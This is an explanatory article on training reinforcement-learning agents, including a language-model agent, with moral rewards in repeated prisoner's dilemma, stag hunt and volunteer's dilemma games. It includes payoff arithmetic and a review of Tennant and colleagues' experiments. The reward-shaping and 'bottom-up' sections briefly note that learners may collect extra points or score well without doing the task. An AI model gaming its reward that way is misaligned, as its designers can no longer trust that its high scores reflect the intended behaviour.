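# Moral rewards for learning agents in repeated social dilemmas, from pairs to larger populations

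## Repeated social dilemmas and the agents that learn to play them

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, or is afraid to cooperate, even though everyone does better if all cooperate. Economists, philosophers and biologists have long used such games to study how cooperation arises, and computer scientists use them to study agents that learn by trial and error. An agent that learns to maximise its own points in a repeated social dilemma usually ends up defecting. If its opponent learns in the same way, both finish with fewer points than if they had cooperated.

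One remedy is to train the agent on a moral reward, a number that the designer computes from a moral rule or aim, such as a rule against betraying someone who has just cooperated or the total welfare of both players. This reward can replace the agent's points in the game or be added to them. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared several such rewards in pairs of small simulated learners. They later studied language models and populations of sixteen agents. It is less clear whether cooperation that two agents learn this way lasts when the opponent, the game or the number of agents changes.

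### Greed, fear and the three standard games

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. A payoff matrix gives the points for each combination. Most of the later experiments use this one, in which the first number goes to the agent and the second to its opponent:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
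| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

These points are the game reward, and a selfish agent is one that trains only on its own game reward. Defecting earns 4 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defecting is therefore one point better whatever the opponent does, but two players who both defect get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. If only one of them defects, the defector exploits the cooperator.

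The two comparisons correspond to two motives, greed and fear. Game theorists write T for the payoff from exploiting a cooperator (4 here), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for being the lone cooperator (0). *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines greed as T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and fear as P − S, the loss a player avoids by defecting against a defector. Both equal 1 in this matrix. Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016), in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, use the words strictly for these payoff differences and not for emotions, and only this sense fits a simple learning program.

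Two other games each keep only one of the motives. The volunteer's dilemma, also known as Chicken, represents a situation in which somebody has to do an unpleasant job and everyone suffers if nobody does. In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can go off alone and settle for a hare. Tennant and colleagues gave these two games the following payoffs in 2023, shown here beside the prisoner's dilemma above:

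| Game | Both cooperate | Agent alone cooperates | Agent alone defects | Both defect | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | 5, 2 | 1, 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag hunt | 5, 5 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | −1 | 1 |

A negative number means that the motive is absent. In the volunteer's dilemma, a player who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating, which gives 2 points rather than 1, so the only motive to defect is the temptation to exploit a cooperator. In the stag hunt, a defector gets at most 4 points while mutual cooperation gives each player 5, so the only reason to defect is doubt that the partner will cooperate.

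The games also differ in their Nash equilibria, the pairs of moves from which neither player gains by switching alone. As *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) explains, a single round of the prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, mutual defection. The stag hunt has two, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and in Chicken the equilibria are the pairs in which exactly one player defects. Cooperation in a stag hunt is weaker evidence that a moral reward has worked, because selfish players who trust each other would cooperate there too.

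Games with the same name can have different payoffs in different experiments. The prisoner's dilemma in the 2023 study gave each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 1. Greed and fear are 1 each, as in the newer matrix, but mutual cooperation is only one point better than mutual defection, rather than two. The index (R − P)/(T − S), which Kitts and colleagues take from the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, is lower for harsher dilemmas. It is 1/3 for the older matrix and 1/2 for the newer one.

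Definitions of a social dilemma also differ. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) requires that 2R be greater than T + S, so that the pair earns most by cooperating. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* has no such condition. The requirement would exclude a version of Chicken in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024), where one-sided defection yields 5 points in total and mutual cooperation only 4. In that game, an agent rewarded for total welfare has a reason to prefer one-sided defection to mutual cooperation, even when it is the one exploited.

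### What repetition adds

In a repeated game, unlike a single round, a player can retaliate against a defection or reciprocate cooperation in the next round. The best-known strategy that does both is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

Suppose a player faces tit-for-tat in the 3/0/4/1 game with a discount factor γ of 0.9 per round, so that a point in the next round is worth 0.9 of a point now and a point two rounds away is worth 0.81. Cooperating forever brings 3 points a round, for a discounted total of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Defecting forever brings 4 points once and 1 point a round afterwards, for a total of 4 + 9 = 13. Alternating between defection and cooperation brings 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on, for a total of about 21. Cooperation earns more than either alternative whenever γ is above 1/3. A selfish player who considers only the current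 round would still defect.

Tit-for-tat is therefore a useful training partner because it rewards cooperation and responds at once to any change in the learner's behaviour. But if two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other copies the defection while the first returns to cooperating, and they keep exploiting each other in turn until another accident breaks the pattern.

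Repetition does not guarantee cooperation either. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* describes four kinds of symmetric equilibrium among players who remember one round. The players may both cooperate, both defect, alternate, or use "equalizers", strategies that fix the opponent's average payoff whatever the opponent does. The equilibrium they reach depends on how they learn.

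### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning an agent tries moves, receives rewards and shifts towards the moves that have paid. The agents of the 2023 study used a method called Q-learning. Each agent observes a state, which in that study is the pair of moves the two players made in the previous round. There are four such pairs and two possible moves in each, so the whole memory of the agent is a table of eight numbers. Each number, a Q-value, estimates the discounted reward that the agent will collect if it makes that move in that state and plays as well as it can afterwards. After every round the agent corrects one of them:

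Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here, s is the state, a is the move the agent made, R is the reward it received (not the payoff for mutual cooperation), and s′ is the new state. The maximum is over the moves a′ available in the new state. The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. Tennant and colleagues used α = 0.01 and γ = 0.90 and started every Q-value at 0.

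Suppose a learner is partway through the game, both players have just cooperated, and its estimate for defecting in this state is 20. It defects, the opponent cooperates, and it receives 4 points. If the best estimate in the new state is also 20, the bracket is 4 + 0.9 × 20 − 20 = 2, and the estimate rises to 20.02. If this opponent usually retaliates, and the learner has therefore come to value the new state at only 15, the bracket is 4 + 0.9 × 15 − 20 = −2.5, and the estimate falls to 19.975. The learner receives the same 4 points in both cases, so retaliation affects the update only through the value of the next state, which is why the discount factor matters so much. A moral reward changes only R in this equation.

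An agent that always chose the move with the highest estimate might never find out that another move was better, so agents explore by picking a move at random with probability ε. In the 2023 experiment, ε fell steadily from 1 (entirely random play) to 0 over 10,000 rounds. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, kept it at 0.05 for moves in the game. Half of those random picks match the move the agent would have made anyway, so an agent that has settled on cooperation still defects in about 2.5% of its moves. An opponent that remembers only one round cannot distinguish these accidental defections from deliberate ones.

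Learning is harder when the opponent is learning too. Each Q-value depends on how the opponent responds, and those responses change as the opponent updates its own Q-values, so what the agent learned earlier may no longer hold. This makes the environment non-stationary, and the usual guarantee that Q-learning will eventually find the best policy does not apply.

This tends to favour defection because, while both players move at random in the early rounds, cooperating brings an average of 1.5 points in the 3/0/4/1 game and defecting brings 2.5. A random opponent does not retaliate, so defecting does not reduce later rewards, and both learners drift towards it. Once one learner has settled on defection, the other gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Presenting their language-model work, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) describe mutual defection as the most likely equilibrium for learning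 agents in such situations.

Other agents have no table of values and use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of their moves directly. A policy is the rule that links states to moves. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, analyse a basic method called REINFORCE, which makes each move more probable in proportion to the reward that followed it. For example, an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 might cooperate half the time and play a single round against an opponent who cooperates. If the agent cooperates and gets 3 points, its probability of cooperating rises from 0.50 to about 0.57. If it defects and gets 4, the probability changes more, falling to about 0.40, because the reward is larger.

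A language model can be an agent of this kind. Its state is the prompt, which in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* contains the payoff matrix as a small table and a sentence about both players' previous moves. The model moves by writing one of two neutral names, "action1" or "action2". Each name takes two tokens, the units of text that a model produces one at a time. After a batch of games, a policy-gradient method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the model's weights so that answers which earned more reward become more probable. PPO limits the size of each change, and a further penalty discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour. The model also receives a penalty for any answer other than the two names. The training prompt includes an instruction to choose the move that would bring the highest possible score in points, so a moral reward may have to teach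 the model to do something else.

### Three ways of adding agents

Researchers mean at least three things by scaling cooperation to "more agents", and each disrupts a different part of what two players can learn.

A population may consist of many agents who still interact in pairs, with partners chosen at random. The payoff matrix stays the same, but retaliation is less likely to reach the agent that provoked it. In a population of sixteen, an agent that exploits its partner has a 1 in 15 chance of meeting that partner again in the next round. Unless agents can see each other's past moves, the victim's retaliation will probably fall on someone else. Kitts and colleagues note that unconditional cooperators cannot last under such mixing, although they can if they mostly meet each other. If members of the population train on different rewards, an agent may also meet a kind opponent in one round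 and a selfish one in the next.

Agents may also choose their partners. In the population experiment of 2024, each of the sixteen agents sees the last move of every other agent, picks one of them and plays a single round. Fifteen past moves can form 32,768 combinations, too many for a practical table, so a small neural network estimates the Q-values. Partner selection gives a selfish agent two conflicting reasons to care about reputations. It can cooperate to attract partners, or look for cooperators to exploit. Other studies replace the learned choice with a fixed rule. Russell and colleagues examine one such rule, "Out-for-Tat", which keeps a pair together only if both have cooperated, so a defector loses its partner instead of facing retaliation from it.

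The change is greatest when many players act in the same game, which makes it a group dilemma. The usual example is the public goods game. Suppose four players each have one point and can put it into a common pot, which grows by 60% before all four share it equally. Each player ends with 1.6 points if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. A player who holds back while the other three contribute ends with 2.2, and a lone contributor with 0.4. Greed and fear are still present, at 0.6 points each, and *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) defines them for any number of players in much the same way. But a player who withholds a contribution to punish one free rider also punishes the two who contributed. Tit-for-tat has no obvious counterpart here, because there is no single last move to copy. People who play such games seem to respond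 to the group as a whole. In the experiments of *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, participants cooperated more after the others had cooperated more.

Success in one of these settings is therefore weak evidence of success in the other two. Chiva Gil, in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, still counts large and diverse populations among the fundamental challenges for cooperation between learning agents. A moral reward might help, since it can give an agent a reason to cooperate even if it never meets the same opponent again. It might also leave the agent defenceless against strangers who have no such reason. Does cooperation learned in pairs persist when agents meet at random, choose their own partners or play games with many players?

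## What each moral reward does to a game

An agent trained on a moral reward learns from different payoffs than those in the original matrix, so in effect it plays a different game. In some of these games, cooperation is the better move whatever the opponent does. In others, mutual defection earns as much as mutual cooperation, or two opposite strategies earn the same reward. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out which case applies before any agent starts to learn.

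### The formulas

Let x be the agent's own payoff in a round, y the opponent's payoff and d the difference between them, ignoring its sign. In 2023 Tennant and colleagues trained agents on these five moral rewards:

| Reward | Value in one round | Depends on | Needed to compute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | x + y | Outcome | Both payoffs |
| Deontological | −ξ if the agent defects after the opponent cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 | Act | Own move, opponent's previous move |
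| Kindness | ξ if the agent cooperates, otherwise 0 | Act | Own move |
| Equality | 1 − d/(x + y) | Outcome | Both payoffs |
| Mixed | β × equality, plus (1 − β) if the agent cooperates | Both | Own move, both payoffs |

They set ξ to 5, close to the highest payoff in their three games, and β to 0.5. In the mixed reward, the kindness bonus is 1 instead of 5, to match the range of the equality score.

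The deontological and kindness rewards do not depend on the payoffs, so a designer can use them unchanged in any game with a move labelled "cooperate", even one in which cooperating makes both players worse off. The utilitarian and equality rewards adapt to the new payoffs, but calculating them requires knowing what both players received. In their language-model work, Tennant and colleagues count the deontological rule's smaller information requirement as a practical advantage, because an agent may have access only to its own observations.

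The rewards also differ in what the agent can know before it moves. The kindness reward depends only on the agent's own choice, while the deontological penalty also depends on a move the opponent has already made. The utilitarian and equality rewards depend on what the opponent does at the same moment, which the agent can only predict.

In Tennant and colleagues' 2024 population experiment, each agent saw only its next partner's last move, which the partner might have made against a different agent. The deontological penalty then becomes a rule about reputation, because it applies to an agent that defects against a partner whose last move was to cooperate, even if the two have never met.

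### The prisoner's dilemma rewritten

With the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, four of the rewards turn the prisoner's dilemma into the following games for the agent:

| | Game reward | Utilitarian | Equality | Kindness | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Agent alone cooperates | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Agent alone defects | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

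Under the utilitarian reward, cooperating earns 2 points more than defecting, whether the opponent cooperates (6 instead of 4) or defects (4 instead of 2), because it always lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 point and raises the opponent's by 3. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) lists variants of this reward that weight the two payoffs differently. In this matrix, cooperation is the better move whenever the opponent's payoff has more than one third the weight of the agent's own.

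The same arithmetic leaves the utilitarian agent open to exploitation. It scores 4 whether it exploits the opponent or is exploited, because the two payoffs have the same sum either way. Against an opponent who will always defect, its best strategy is to always cooperate. Retaliation could increase its total reward only by changing the opponent's behaviour. A round of punishment lowers total welfare by 2 points, and each later round of mutual cooperation yields 2 points more than a round of exploitation.

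The equality reward turns the game into one of matching moves. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both score 1, although mutual cooperation gives each player three times as many points, and any mismatch scores 0. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns p on average and defecting earns 1 − p. Early in training, when both players move at random, the two moves earn the same on average, so the reward doesn't push the learner towards either. Later, the learner does best by making the move its opponent makes more often. The program scores each round separately, so two players who take turns exploiting each other get 0 every time, even though their points are equal over any two consecutive rounds.

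Another fairness reward listed in *Hybrid Approaches* avoids some of this. It is inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what people would choose if they did not know which position in society they would occupy. The reward is the payoff of the worse-off player, which in this matrix is 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 when one player exploits the other. The agent still does best by matching its opponent, but it now gets a higher reward from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection, and cooperating is the better choice whenever the opponent cooperates more than a quarter of the time. The 2023 study measured this minimum payoff as an outcome but trained no agent on it.

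The kindness reward creates the simplest learning problem. Cooperating earns 5 and defecting earns 0 whatever the opponent does, so the opponent's learning doesn't change which move is better.

In the mixed reward, the balance between kindness and equality depends on β and on the payoffs. Cooperating with a cooperator satisfies both components, but against a defector they conflict, because cooperating is kind while defecting equalizes the payoffs. With β at 0.5 and the payoffs above, each move against a defector scores 0.5. In the 2023 study, a lone cooperator gets 1 point and the defector 4, so the equality score for exploitation is 0.4 instead of 0. With β still at 0.5, cooperating with a defector then earns 0.7 and defecting earns 0.5. Defecting earns more only if β exceeds 0.625.

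### What the deontological reward leaves open

The deontological reward needs a table of its own, because it depends on the opponent's previous move and not on the current one:

| | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent cooperated in the previous round | 0 | −5 |
| Opponent defected in the previous round | 0 | 0 |

After the opponent defects, cooperating and defecting earn the agent the same reward. Looking further ahead does not break the tie, because the agent can avoid every future penalty after either move. Always cooperating and tit-for-tat both earn the maximum total of 0, even though always cooperating lets a selfish opponent exploit the agent in every round and tit-for-tat does not.

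Training cannot determine whether the deontological Q-learning agents of 2023 retaliate against a defector. Their estimates all start at 0 and no deontological reward is positive, so the estimate for cooperating stays at exactly 0 in every state. The estimate for defecting after a defection also stays at 0, so the trained agent's response to a defection depends on how the program breaks ties. If the program picks the first move on its list and cooperation comes first, the agent will cooperate with a persistent defector forever, and an observer might wrongly attribute this to the moral rule.

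Because of the one-round delay, an agent can also exploit a cooperating opponent without penalty if that opponent defected in the previous round. And when an accidental defection leads two tit-for-tat players to take turns defecting, only the first defection incurs the 5-point penalty, because each later one follows a defection by the other player.

Tennant and colleagues also combined this penalty with the game reward when they trained a language model, setting ξ to 3. After the opponent has cooperated, cooperating earns 3 or 0, depending on the opponent's current move, and defecting earns 1 or −2. After the opponent has defected, the penalty doesn't apply and so gives no reason to prefer either move, but the game reward makes defecting a point better. An agent that looked only at the current round would therefore copy its opponent's last move, as tit-for-tat does.

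The size of ξ matters much more in this combination. When the penalty is the only reward, any positive ξ makes the same strategies optimal, which helps explain why smaller values did not change the overall results in the 2024 population. When the agent also earns points, a large enough gain from defecting outweighs the penalty. If exploiting a cooperator earned 10 points instead of 4, defecting after cooperation would bring 7 after the penalty, and cooperating only 3. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) notes the same weakness in some other methods of ethical training, which do not guarantee that an agent will keep to a principle when breaking it brings a much larger reward.

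### The same rewards in other games

The outcome-based rewards depend on the payoff matrix. The next table gives the utilitarian reward for each outcome and the equality reward for the two outcomes in which somebody defects, since the equality reward for mutual cooperation is always 1.

| Game | Utilitarian: both cooperate | Utilitarian: one defects | Utilitarian: both defect | Equality: one defects | Equality: both defect |
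|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (3/0/4/1) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (2023 study) | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Volunteer's dilemma (2023 study) | 8 | 7 | 2 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Stag hunt (2023 study) | 10 | 5 | 4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Chicken (language-model study) | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 | undefined |

In the first four games, each defection lowers the total payoff, so a utilitarian agent should always cooperate. An agent that had learned to maximise total welfare would therefore behave the same as one that had only learned to cooperate. The two would behave differently in Chicken. In the language-model version, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points, a lone cooperator gets 1, a lone defector gets 4, and mutual defection gives both players nothing. One-sided defection brings the highest total, so a utilitarian agent should defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector.

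Two utilitarian agents in this game both want the highest combined payoff, which is 5 when exactly one of them defects, but they have to settle which one that will be. If both defect, the total is 0. When the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating produces an average total of 5 − p and defecting produces 5p, so defecting is better only when p is above 5/6. A utilitarian agent should therefore exploit an opponent who reliably cooperates and cooperate with one who moves at random.

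The equality formula is undefined in the last cell of the table, where both payoffs are zero and the fraction becomes 0/0, so the programmer has to choose a value. Since the payoffs are equal, 1 is the natural choice, but it would score the worst outcome in the game as highly as mutual cooperation. This problem does not arise in the 2023 games, where every payoff is positive. Negative payoffs can also push the score outside its intended range. For example, payoffs of 3 and −1 give an equality score of −1.

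Adding 1 to each payoff in the 3/0/4/1 game makes no difference to a selfish agent, but it also raises the equality score for exploitation from 0 to a third, because the formula measures the gap between payoffs relative to their total. The score is therefore meaningful only once the designer has decided what a payoff of zero represents.

For their mixed population, Tennant and colleagues reversed four of the rewards to create antisocial agents. The anti-utilitarian reward is −(x + y), and the inequality reward is d/(x + y). The aggression reward gives ξ for any defection, and the malicious deontological reward gives ξ for defecting after the opponent has cooperated. These agents are not always hostile. An inequality agent gets the same reward for being exploited as for exploiting. A malicious deontological agent is rewarded only if its opponent cooperates first, so against tit-for-tat it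 would do best by repeatedly cooperating twice and then defecting twice.

The formulas above are for two players. The utilitarian sum extends easily to larger games, but extending the deontological rule requires deciding whose previous move counts.

### Shaping rewards that leave the best strategy unchanged

Adding to a reward does not always change what an agent should do. Designers often give a learner extra points along the way to help it find a good strategy sooner, a practice known as reward shaping. This can go wrong if the learner finds a way to collect the extra points without doing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that rules this out. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this amount whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

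F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. Over the whole game, every potential except the starting state's is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting state's potential remains in the sum of the extra rewards. The agent cannot influence where it starts, so the ranking of its strategies stays the same.

Suppose a designer tries to encourage cooperation this way, with a potential of 5 for every state in which the agent has just cooperated and 0 for every other state. With γ at 0.9, an agent that starts from a potential of 0 and cooperates receives an extra 4.5 points. In the next round it loses 5 points for leaving that state, which are worth 4.5 after discounting, so the loss cancels the bonus. The kindness reward also gives 5 points for cooperating, but the agent keeps them.

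The result holds for any fixed behaviour of the opponent, so this kind of shaping does not change an agent's best responses or the equilibria of the game, although it may change which equilibrium two learners reach. Cooperation already earns a patient selfish agent the most against tit-for-tat, and shaping might help the agent discover this sooner. A selfish agent should defect against an opponent who always defects, with or without shaping. Moral rewards can produce cooperation there only by changing the best strategy, which is also why a badly chosen one can do harm.

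### Why write a moral principle as a reward

Tennant and colleagues defend moral rewards as a compromise between two older approaches. In the top-down approach, engineers write explicit rules that the system must obey. These rules are easy to inspect, but a complete set is hard to write, and the rules may conflict. Tennant and colleagues give an example from Isaac Asimov's stories, in which a robot stands still while its human colleagues are in danger because moving in either direction risks breaking one of its laws. In the bottom-up approach, the system infers moral preferences from examples or from people's judgements of its answers. It can learn preferences that nobody managed to write down, but the principle it is learning is never stated, and it may find ways to score well without behaving well.

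A moral reward keeps the principle explicit and leaves the agent to learn how to act on it. Tennant and colleagues place this method between reinforcement learning with hard constraints, where a supervising program removes forbidden moves before the agent chooses, and Constitutional AI, where a language model judges another model's answers against written principles. One advantage of a moral reward is that anyone can check it by hand, as the tables above show. But a clear reward does not guarantee predictable behaviour, as the tie in the deontological reward shows. The method also requires numerical payoffs and, for some of the rewards, a fixed list of moves. Tennant and colleagues leave open how to obtain these in open-ended tasks.

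*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that an earlier proposal for combining rules with learning may work as a teaching strategy but "does not add up to genuine ethical reasoning". The objection also applies to moral rewards, because the designer decides before training that betraying a cooperator is wrong, and the agent simply receives a reward of −5 for doing it.

### Bentham, Kant and Aristotle in a single number

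The formulas for the rewards capture less than their names suggest. The kindness reward gives an agent 5 points for cooperating, whether its partner is friendly or has exploited it a thousand times. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues, 2022) describes virtue in Aristotle's sense as an excellence of character that enables a person to do the right thing in the right situation and for the right reasons. Virtue takes practical wisdom, which comes with experience, and it lies between extremes, as courage lies between cowardice and recklessness. The kindness reward, however, has no point at which cooperation becomes excessive.

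Researchers have rarely tried to build virtue into learning agents. In their systematic review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) classed four papers as virtue ethics and about a dozen each as consequentialist and deontological. They attributed the difference to the difficulty of writing virtues in code. They also classed any work that codified social norms and then optimised a reward as deontological, so the kindness reward would probably count as deontological too.

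Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue more generally, in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, that rules secure compliance without forming lasting habits, and that a single reward compresses several moral considerations into one number, which hides the trade-offs between them. Under the mixed reward in the 3/0/4/1 game, for example, an agent scores 0.5 for kindness when it cooperates and its opponent exploits it, and the same 0.5 for equality when both defect. A multi-objective method would keep the two scores separate, and the designer would have to choose openly between them.

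Both groups of critics are interested in a method that works on the agent's policy. The designer writes down a template of virtuous behaviour, such as taking the honest action most of the time, and the training objective subtracts a penalty that grows as the agent's choices move away from the template. This encourages a tendency instead of rewarding single acts. Yet the agent still maximises one number, the reward minus the penalty, and the designer still has to choose the template and the weight of the penalty. Ghasemi and Crowley concede that standard reinforcement learning may be unable to avoid this reduction to a single number. Their paper is a critique and a research plan, and it has no experiments to show that the alternative works better.

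In *MoralReason* (2025), reinforcement learning moved a language model's answers to written moral dilemmas towards utilitarian or deontological reasoning, but training for virtue had little effect. The paper's explanation is that the model already leaned towards virtue before training. Virtue may therefore have seemed harder to train only because the model had little left to gain.

Calling the penalty for betraying a cooperator "deontological" is also problematic. Deontological theories judge acts by duties, and the best known is Immanuel Kant's. For Kant, a moral principle must be one that a person could will everybody to follow, and it binds people whatever they want. Tennant and colleagues took the penalty from research by the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher on conditional cooperation, a social norm under which people cooperate with those who cooperate. The agent's duty to its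 opponent thus depends on the opponent's last move, and the agent complies because it loses points for violations. Kant would have called this a hypothetical imperative, a rule that applies only to someone who wants a certain result. The *homo moralis* utility used in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) comes closer to Kant's test, because it gives weight to what would happen if the other player acted the same way.

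Even the utilitarian reward, the most faithful of the set, assumes that a point is worth the same to both players and leaves out everyone outside the game.

The designers do not dispute much of this. In the 2023 study they call their agents "very simplified forms of ethical systems" and a starting point for more complex ones. In *Hybrid Approaches*, Tennant and colleagues add that moral theories also simplify human life and have still been useful for centuries. The first reply is fair if readers take the labels as names for formulas, so that a deontological agent's poor results are evidence about a particular penalty and not about Kant's theory. The second is less convincing because Kant's theory simplifies the circumstances of an act but keeps the reasons for it, which the reward leaves out.

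Ghasemi and Crowley would judge an agent by whether its good behaviour lasts when its partners or incentives change. This test is useful and does not depend on what the reward is called. But an agent that has learned to cooperate unconditionally would pass, since it cooperates whatever its partners or incentives. To be virtuous in Aristotle's sense, it would also have to recognise when it should stop cooperating.

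## Two moral learners in three games: the 2023 experiment

We can calculate from a moral reward what an agent should learn, but two agents learning at the same time may not learn it. In 2023 Tennant and colleagues tested this with six types of agent, one selfish and one for each of the five moral rewards. They paired every type with itself and with every other type, and ran each of the 21 pairings 100 times in each of three games.

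Each run lasted 10,000 rounds, and each agent kept the same partner throughout. Exploration had fallen to zero by the last round, so each agent made the move with the highest Q-value. The main results describe only this last round, so "exploitation in 100% of runs" means that one agent defected and the other cooperated in the last round of all 100 runs.

In the study's prisoner's dilemma, a player earns 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 4 for defecting alone and 1 for cooperating alone. In the same order, the payoffs are 4, 1, 5 and 2 in the volunteer's dilemma, and 5, 2, 4 and 1 in the stag hunt.

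The utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents ended up behaving alike against other learners, so the table groups them as "cooperative agents":

| Pairing | Prisoner's dilemma | Volunteer's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperative agents | 100% mutual cooperation | 100% mutual cooperation | 100% mutual cooperation |
| Selfish and cooperative | Selfish agent exploits in 100% | Selfish agent exploits in 56–57%, over 40% mutual cooperation | Selfish agent exploits in up to 43%, over 55% mutual cooperation |
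| Two selfish agents | 100% mutual defection | 21% mutual cooperation, at most 25% mutual defection | 36% mutual defection |
| Selfish and equality | 100% mutual defection | 34% mutual cooperation | 45% mutual cooperation, 42% mutual defection |
| Two equality agents | 50% mutual defection | 40% mutual defection | 48% mutual defection |

### Exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma

The selfish agent learned to defect against every opponent. The four cooperative agents never defected, so they earned 3 points a round with each other and 1 against a selfish agent, which earned 4.

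These numbers create a problem for anyone choosing an agent's reward. Suppose two designers each want their own agent to collect as many points as possible. If both choose the utilitarian reward, each agent gets 3 points per round. If both choose the selfish reward, each gets 2. If only one chooses the selfish reward, that designer's agent gets 4 and the other gets 1. The designers now face the original prisoner's dilemma themselves. The moral rewards solve the dilemma for the two agents only if something else persuades both designers to use them.

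### Chance in the other two games

Selfish agents sometimes cooperate in the volunteer's dilemma and the stag hunt, but in the volunteer's dilemma this is poor evidence that they have learned to cooperate. Two selfish agents in that game both cooperate in 21% of rounds and both defect in at most 25%, which is close to what would happen if they tossed coins (25% for each).

The selfish agent's results against cooperative agents are more surprising, because it often makes the worse move. These partners always cooperate by the end of training, so in the volunteer's dilemma the selfish agent should always defect, which earns 5 points instead of 4. It does so in only 56–57% of runs. In the stag hunt it should always cooperate, which also earns 5 points instead of 4, but it defects in up to 43% of runs. Tennant and colleagues found that the selfish agent did learn the better move in both games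 when its partner followed a fixed strategy of always cooperating.

Unlike a fixed partner, a learning partner begins by moving at random. Against a random partner, cooperating and defecting both earn 3 points on average in the volunteer's dilemma and the stag hunt, so which move gets ahead early on depends on chance. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns an average of 2 points and defecting earns 3, so the selfish agent has a reason to defect from the first round.

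If one move's Q-value gets ahead early, it can stay ahead for a long time. Every Q-value starts at 0, but with a discount factor of 0.9, a move that brings 4 points in every round is eventually worth about 40. The agent chooses the leading move more often, so it updates that move's estimate more often and brings it closer to its full value, while the other estimate lags behind.

Tennant and colleagues showed how strong this effect can be by reducing exploration to a constant 5% and letting each type play the prisoner's dilemma against its own kind. Pairs of utilitarian agents, which had always cooperated before, ended in each of the four possible combinations of moves in about a quarter of runs. Selfish pairs split evenly between mutual defection, exploitation by the first agent and exploitation by the second. The researchers attribute these results to early experience, after which the agents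 remained stuck.

Deontological and kindness agents still cooperated. Their rewards make an early mistake easy to correct, since a wrong move is never rewarded. A utilitarian agent gets at least 4 points a round, even when both players defect, which makes defection look better than a move it has hardly tried. A kindness agent gets nothing for defecting and 5 points for its first cooperative move. The utilitarian agent therefore needs more exploration to learn the same behaviour, although all these rewards favour cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

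### Selfish agents that ignore retaliation

The study also trained each type of agent against four fixed strategies: always cooperate, always defect, move at random, and tit-for-tat. In the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish agent learned to defect against all four.

This is a mistake against tit-for-tat, because with the study's payoffs and discount factor, cooperating forever is worth 30 points, alternating about 26, and defecting forever 22. Lack of time probably doesn't explain the mistake, since a rough calculation from the update rule puts cooperation ahead after about 1,200 rounds.

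In all three games, the selfish agent behaves as one would expect of a player who considers only the current round. Such a player always defects in the prisoner's dilemma. In the volunteer's dilemma, it plays the opposite of tit-for-tat's next move, so the two take turns exploiting each other. In the stag hunt, it matches tit-for-tat's next move, and the pair stays in mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending on where it started. Tennant and colleagues report the same three patterns, with an even split between the two outcomes in each of the last two games. They do not explain why a discount factor of 0.9 had so little effect.

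The experiment provides limited evidence about exploitation because none of the four cooperative agents retaliated reliably. A selfish agent therefore had a strong incentive to exploit them. A moral agent that did retaliate might teach a far-sighted selfish opponent to cooperate, but these selfish agents did not learn to cooperate even with a tit-for-tat opponent.

### Equality agents and the mixed reward

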